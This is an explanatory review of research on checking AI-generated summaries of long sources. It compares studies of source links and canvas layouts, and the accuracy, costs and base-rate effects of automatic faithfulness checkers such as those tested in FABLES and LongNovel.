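Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, studied summaries that were each drawn from 60 news articles. Their 18 participants always had links, highlighted evidence and a model's verdict on each claim, and only the arrangement of the articles changed. One version listed the articles, much as NotebookLM does. The other two spread them over a large canvas, one by how they related to the summary and the other by how similar they were to each other.

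Participants averaged 6.33 correct answers out of ten with the list and 8.61 with either canvas. The canvas arranged around the summary also cut the average time from 12.3 to 8.2 minutes. More than half of the improvement in accuracy came from identifying the topics in the articles and estimating how many articles discussed a topic, and neither task involved checking whether a claim was faithful.

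The canvases made little difference on the tasks closest to such a check. Participants were no better at identifying a claim without evidence. One canvas may have helped them find a contradicted claim, but the overall comparison between the three arrangements wasn't statistically significant. Participants may also have needed little judgement of their own because the model's verdicts were on the screen, so the study can't show whether they would have caught a mistaken verdict.

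When participants had to choose the articles that supported a verdict on a summary sentence, the canvas arranged around the summary made them more confident but no more accurate. This result resembles the trust that Do and colleagues found.

### Why the results differ

The studies compare different things, and only two of them measured how accurately people judged claims or answers both with and without links.

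| Study | What people judged | Source | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | Summary clauses | A story of about 5,200 words | Accuracy and time, with and without highlights |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Answers to questions | A maths problem or a short passage | Accuracy and time, with and without highlights |
| Do and colleagues | One answer | One paragraph | Ratings, with and without links |
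| Lin and colleagues | Answers to questions | Single documents from four fields | Ratings of two kinds of passage |
| Worledge and colleagues | Sentences in answers | Quotations from web pages and other texts | Time for different kinds of wording |
| Xu and colleagues | Summaries | 60 news articles | Accuracy and time for different layouts, all with links |

None of these studies compared summaries of a book or a 200-page report with and without source links. The closest evidence that links help comes from the pilot study of heart failure records, but its physicians had both the summaries and the links, so we can't tell how much of the time they saved was due to the links.

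Source length probably explains part of the disagreement. An annotator can read a 5,200-word story in about 20 minutes, and after that, highlights save little time. Links could save much more time with longer sources. Lin and colleagues work with journalists who have over 3,500 police cases to review, and one case file in their example runs to 35 pages. An engineer on that project built a keyword tool that marked passages likely to name the officers involved. It cut review time to a seventh, but it also marked many irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones. This is one team's experience with a narrow question, but it suggests why people with long documents want links even if an experiment on short stories found little benefit.

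Links save time mainly on true claims, so how much they help also depends on the share of false ones. In the earlier example of searching the footbridge report, 18 supported claims took 90 minutes to check and two unsupported ones took 80. If a good link lets the reader confirm each supported claim in one minute, the total falls from 170 minutes to 98, but the two unsupported claims still take 80. A reader who accepts those two because each has a link to a related page will finish in about 20 minutes and miss both errors.

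The experiments may also understate this temptation. About half of the material was false in the studies by Krishna, Nguyen, Do and their colleagues, so people had frequent reminders that something could be wrong. Someone who follows 20 links in a good summary and finds support each time has less reason to read the next passage closely. None of the studies tested this, but the risk is plausible when only 2 percent of claims are false.

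A summary's wording affects how much checking the reader has to do after following a link. If the summary quotes the report, the reader only has to check that the quotation isn't out of context. If it says that the council "ignored repeated warnings", the reader has to decide whether the linked letters were warnings and whether the council ignored them. Models mostly restate and combine what a long report says, so readers of their summaries more often have to make such judgments.

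People who know the subject need less context to check a summary against a linked passage. In the BLIP study, readers could tell that "we employed 29,239 people" referred to Amazon without seeing the name. A lawyer who took a deposition could probably judge a summary sentence from one linked line of testimony, while a colleague who wasn't there might need several pages of context and might also be more likely to accept a line that only looks right.

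### Omissions have no links

In all of these studies except Xu and colleagues', the links start from something in a summary or an answer, so they can't lead a reader to what the summary left out, such as the engineer's recommendation on page 152 of the footbridge report. A reader who finds every link accurate may even become more confident in a summary with such an omission.

Readers can find some omissions by starting from the source instead of the summary. In one example, Xu and colleagues arranged 30 business articles and 30 science articles on a canvas, with similar articles close together. Markers for the summary's sentences appear near the articles that contributed most to them. Nearly all the markers are among the business articles, and there are none near a group of 26 articles on dark matter and scramjets, a type of jet engine. The user can see that the summary largely ignored the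 science. This is the researchers' own demonstration, but their participants were also much better at identifying the topics in a collection when they had a canvas instead of a list.

The same idea would work less well for a single omission in one report. Suppose a program shades every page that the footbridge summary cites. If the summary has 20 sentences and each links to two different pages, 160 of the 200 pages stay unshaded, and most of them didn't need to be cited. A whole unshaded chapter might be worth checking, but page 152 would look the same as the other 159 unshaded pages. To find the recommendation on that page, the reader would have to read it or have a list of important facts drawn from the report itself.

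## How well automatic checkers work on long sources

Automatic checkers assess whether a passage supports a claim, as a reader must after following a link. Most checkers for long sources either retrieve a few passages and check the claim against them, or give a model the whole source along with the claim.

### Judging a claim against a few passages

A retrieval checker finds the few source passages that best match each claim in a summary, and a model then decides whether they support it. The model reads only a page or two per claim, so the method takes little compute and works with sources of any length. VeriFact searches patients' notes this way.

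Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a version of the design from *LongDocFACTScore* (2023). For each summary sentence, software finds the $K$ source sentences closest in meaning and adds a few neighbouring sentences to each, which makes $K$ short passages. The checker scores the summary sentence against each passage separately and keeps the highest score:

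$$\text{score}(s) = \max_{k \in \{1, \dots, K\}} M(s, d_k)$$

Here $s$ is the summary sentence, $d_k$ is one of the passages, and $M$ is the checker's score for the pair. The summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

Keeping the highest score makes sense because one supporting passage is usually enough. But the checker never combines passages, so it would give a low score to a true claim that a company bought two startups if the source described each purchase in a different place. It can also pass a false claim, such as a summary of the footbridge report that blames corroded bolts, because page 48 supports that claim, despite the later laboratory tests.

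Mujahid and colleagues tested six checkers, released between 2021 and 2024, on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to keep it faithful. A similar change to the footbridge summary would turn "The council kept the bridge open" into "The council did not close the bridge". A good checker should give the original and the rewrite the same score, but all six checkers' scores changed to some extent. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, though it had trouble with negations, especially in the court summaries. Scores were also less reliable for sentences that resembled many parts of the source, as "The inquiry was critical of the council's management" would in the footbridge report. The test measured consistency, so it doesn't show how many false claims each checker would miss.

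### Judging a claim against the whole source

In the second design, a model reads the entire source and judges one claim, then starts again with the next claim. There is no search step that could fail, but the model has to process the source once per claim, which takes 2.9 million tokens for a 24-claim summary of an average *FABLES* book. In 2024, Kim and colleagues paid about $1,070 to have Claude 3 Opus judge 723 claims this way. That is $1.48 per claim, not much less than the $1.65 per claim they paid their human readers.

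Another variant takes less compute because the model gets the source and the full summary only once. In the example prompts in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), the model has to list every fact in the summary that the source contradicts or doesn't support. This means it must split the summary into claims, find the evidence and judge every claim in one answer.

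Both variants depend on the model using all of a long text equally well. Deng and colleagues tested models on 16 novels in HAMLET and found that the models recalled fewer fine details from the middle of a book than from its beginning or end. They also compared two checkers that used GPT-4o. The checker given the full novel agreed with experts on 52.9 percent of summary sentences, while the one given only the relevant 4,000-token passage agreed on 91.6 percent, at about a twentieth of the cost.

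The second checker had a large advantage because it received the right passage, which someone checking an ordinary summary would first have to find. The comparison may also be unfair to the full-novel checker. If the experts judged sentences against the passage alone, they would have rejected details that appear only elsewhere in the novel, which the full-novel checker would have been right to accept. Still, the result suggests that finding the evidence is a large part of the problem.

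### The *FABLES* test of 2024

Kim and colleagues tried both designs on 723 claims from seven *FABLES* books, each short enough to fit in the models' context windows. Readers had labelled 654 of the claims faithful and 69 unfaithful. The researchers left out another 143 claims that readers had marked "partial support" or "can't verify", which made the test easier than checking a whole summary.

The retrieval design used a keyword search to pick five passages of up to 256 tokens each. The researchers also tested the checker with no evidence and, separately, with the quotations readers supplied.

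| Evidence | Checker | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| Readers' quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| Five retrieved passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.582 |

Despite its low F1 with retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo caught more false claims with five passages than with the whole book, an average of 57 percent per book compared with 41 percent. But with five passages it also rejected a third of the true claims, compared with 7 percent with the whole book. With the readers' quotations, it caught 83 percent of the false claims and rejected nearly half of the true ones.

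A checker given little text rejects too many true claims because it often lacks the text that supports them. With the whole book, a checker accepts too many false claims, probably because it can find something that seems to fit them. Longer retrieved passages improved the results, but Claude 3 Opus with the whole book was still better at identifying false claims.

Claude 3 Opus caught 41 of the 69 false claims and wrongly flagged 31 of the 654 true ones. Its mistakes most often involved non-narrative information, common-sense reasoning or confusion between characters. About three quarters of the false claims that it or GPT-4 Turbo accepted when given the whole book required combining evidence from several places, compared with 63 percent of all the false claims in the seven books.

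### How one checker can look excellent and poor

Claude 3 Opus's scores of 0.955 and 0.582 are calculated from the same 723 verdicts. A program that passed every claim would score 0.950 on faithful claims, so the 0.955 is less impressive than it looks. Such a program would also be right about 90 percent of all the claims, and Claude 3 Opus was barely more accurate, at 92 percent.

The table shows how a checker that catches 60 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones, close to Claude 3 Opus's rates, would perform on 1,000 claims. In the first column, 9.5 percent of the claims are false, as in the *FABLES* test, and in the second, 2 percent are false.

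| | 95 false claims | 20 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 57 | 12 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Flags that are correct | 56% | 20% |
| F1 on false claims | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Cleared claims that are false | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 24-claim summaries that keep a false claim | 61% | 18% |

The last row uses the earlier formula for the chance of at least one error, and assumes that missed errors also fall at random. In the first column, the checker misses 40 percent of the false claims, so 3.8 percent of all claims are false and get through. For 24 claims, this gives

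$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^{24} \approx 0.61$$

The checker more than halves the share of false claims, from 9.5 to 4.2 percent, yet about six summaries in ten still contain one.

The summaries in the second column contain far fewer false claims. The checker is the same, but its F1 falls by half and four out of five of its flags are false alarms. A low F1 may therefore result from either a weak checker or accurate summaries, and scores from tests with different shares of false claims aren't directly comparable.

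### Tests with newer models

The *FABLES* scores come from models that are now obsolete. More recent work suggests that checkers have improved, but no one has repeated the *FABLES* test with current models.

*A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) compared checkers on four datasets of long documents, with summaries by systems ranging from those before large language models to commercial models. The advanced checkers found more of the errors in older summaries, but they struggled with false alarms and fine-grained errors. If the newer summaries contained fewer errors, we would expect some of these false alarms, based on the table above. Zhong and Litman also concluded that continuous scores were more reliable than yes-or-no verdicts for comparing checkers.

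The most recent book-length results from a brief search are in *LongNovel* (2026). Its test set has 600 summaries of English and Chinese fiction, half of them with errors. Some errors are mistakes that models made when summarising. Models planted the others in faithful summaries, for example by changing a name, a number or the cause of an event. The checker receives the source and the whole summary and gives a score from 0 to 5. A summary that scores below 3 counts as unfaithful.

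The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of faulty summaries the checker caught and the percentage of faithful summaries it passed. Guessing would score 50.

| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.5 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77 | 81 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68 | 67 |

*LongNovel* reports that performance tends to fall as sources get longer. Scores fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most of the older models in the test, but DeepSeek V4 Flash did at least as well at 100,000 tokens as at 16,000. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score of 83 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 75 to 90, because the test included only 100 summaries at each of the two longest lengths. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score at 100,000 tokens to 75 but made little difference to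 GPT-5.2's.

At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Flash was about equally good at catching faulty summaries and passing faithful ones. If half of all summaries were faulty, a pass from this checker would raise the chance that a summary is faithful from 50 to 83 percent. Checking 12 of 23 claims and finding no errors, as in the earlier sampling example, raised that chance by about as much. The checker is far quicker for someone who hasn't read the book, but neither method gives enough certainty for legal work.

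The test also has limits. A checker can correctly reject a summary for the wrong reason, as one model did with a claim in NoCha. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Because a summary with a score of 3 counts as faithful, some summaries labeled faithful may contain small errors.

Training on similar examples raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 48 to 76 at 100,000 tokens, slightly above GPT-5.2's score. But the same process produced the errors in the training and test examples, so the trained model might do much worse on an ordinary summary.

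*LongNovel* also tried retrieval. Software cut each summary into pieces of about 75 characters, matched each piece with a passage, and counted the summary as faithful only if every piece passed. GPT-5.2 did about as well this way as with the whole text. DeepSeek V3, an older model, fell from 67 to 50 at 100,000 tokens, and a score of 50 is no better than guessing. *LongNovel* attributes the drop to the number of separate decisions. A checker that wrongly rejects 1 percent of faithful pieces will reject 55 percent of faithful summaries that have 80 pieces.

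VeriTrail is the best recent comparison with *FABLES* for checking single claims about books. Using GPT-4o, it had 71 percent recall and 76 percent precision, compared with 59 and 57 percent for Claude 3 Opus in *FABLES*. However, VeriTrail was tested on different summaries and needed access to all the intermediate summaries.

### When one model writes and checks

A model that misunderstood a scene while writing a summary may misunderstand it again while checking the summary. The *FABLES* test offers a little evidence of this. Given the whole book, GPT-4 Turbo caught only 3 of the 17 false claims in its own summaries, but 25 of the 52 in other models' summaries. The 17 don't seem to have been unusually subtle, because Claude 3 Opus caught 9 of them.

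GPT-4 Turbo was also more lenient with its own true claims, flagging none of the 107 but 48 of the 547 by other models. It may therefore accept anything phrased the way it would phrase it, as well as repeat its own misreadings. Seventeen false claims are too few to establish either explanation. Claude 3 Opus missed the only false claim in its own summaries, but a single claim is even weaker evidence.

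Using a different company's model as the checker is sensible, but different models can make the same mistakes. *LongNovel* combined DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by majority vote. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote should have been right about 87 percent of the time at 64,000 tokens and 84 percent at 100,000. It was right 83 and 82 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than DeepSeek V4 Flash alone. The shortfall suggests that the models share some mistakes, although differences this small could be due to chance. Even with independent mistakes, the two weaker models could have added little at 100,000 tokens.

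A checker that agrees with people isn't necessarily accurate either. *Averaging Bias* points out that if annotators forgive a small error in a mostly correct summary, a checker that does the same will agree with them more often than a strict one. It warns that rankings based on such labels may favor the wrong checker. The *FABLES* test could have a similar problem. Readers who relied on memory may have missed some errors, so some of the 31 flags counted as false alarms by Claude 3 Opus may have been correct.

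### Using a checker to direct a person's attention

A checker that is too unreliable to confirm that a summary is faithful can still show a person which claims to check first. In the *FABLES* test, Claude 3 Opus flagged 72 of the 723 claims. A person who checked only those 10 percent would have found 41 errors, or 59 percent of the total. A random sample of the same size would have contained about seven errors.

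How much time a checker saves depends on which kinds of claims it flags. In the earlier footbridge report example, looking up a supported claim took five minutes and an unsupported one took 40. At the *FABLES* error rate, a 24-claim summary contains 2.3 false claims on average, and looking up all 24 claims takes about 200 minutes. The checker in the illustration would flag 1.4 of the false claims and 1.1 true ones. Looking up only those takes about an hour but leaves an average of 0.9 false claims per summary unchecked.

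The reader spends most of that hour on claims for which they find nothing. A checker is therefore more helpful if it separates claims that the source contradicts from claims that the source merely doesn't support, as one of the prompts in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* does. If the checker reports a contradiction and gives the page, the reader can confirm it in a minute or two. If it reports that it found no support, the reader has to do the full search to confirm that.

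Readers can also spot a bad flag from the checker's explanation before opening the source. In *LongNovel*, models sometimes flagged a sentence and offered a "correction" identical to the original, and most of those sentences were faithful. Some explanations first identified an error, then concluded that there wasn't one. Models also rejected summaries for using different words or leaving out minor details. A reader can dismiss the identical corrections immediately, but may still need to check a difference in wording against the source.

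The manual review in *Averaging Bias* showed that flags can be worth following up even when people have already approved the text. But it covered only sentences that all five models had flagged, and requiring such agreement would miss errors that only one or two models detect.

Claims that the checker doesn't flag pose the greater risk. The checker in the *FABLES* test cleared 651 claims, of which 28, or about one in 23, were false. A reader who treats every unflagged claim as confirmed will accept all 28. A reader who needs to know why the bridge collapsed would do better to look up that claim in the source, whatever the checker's verdict. Claim checkers also can't detect what a summary leaves out, so finding omissions requires a separate tool such as OmitEHR.
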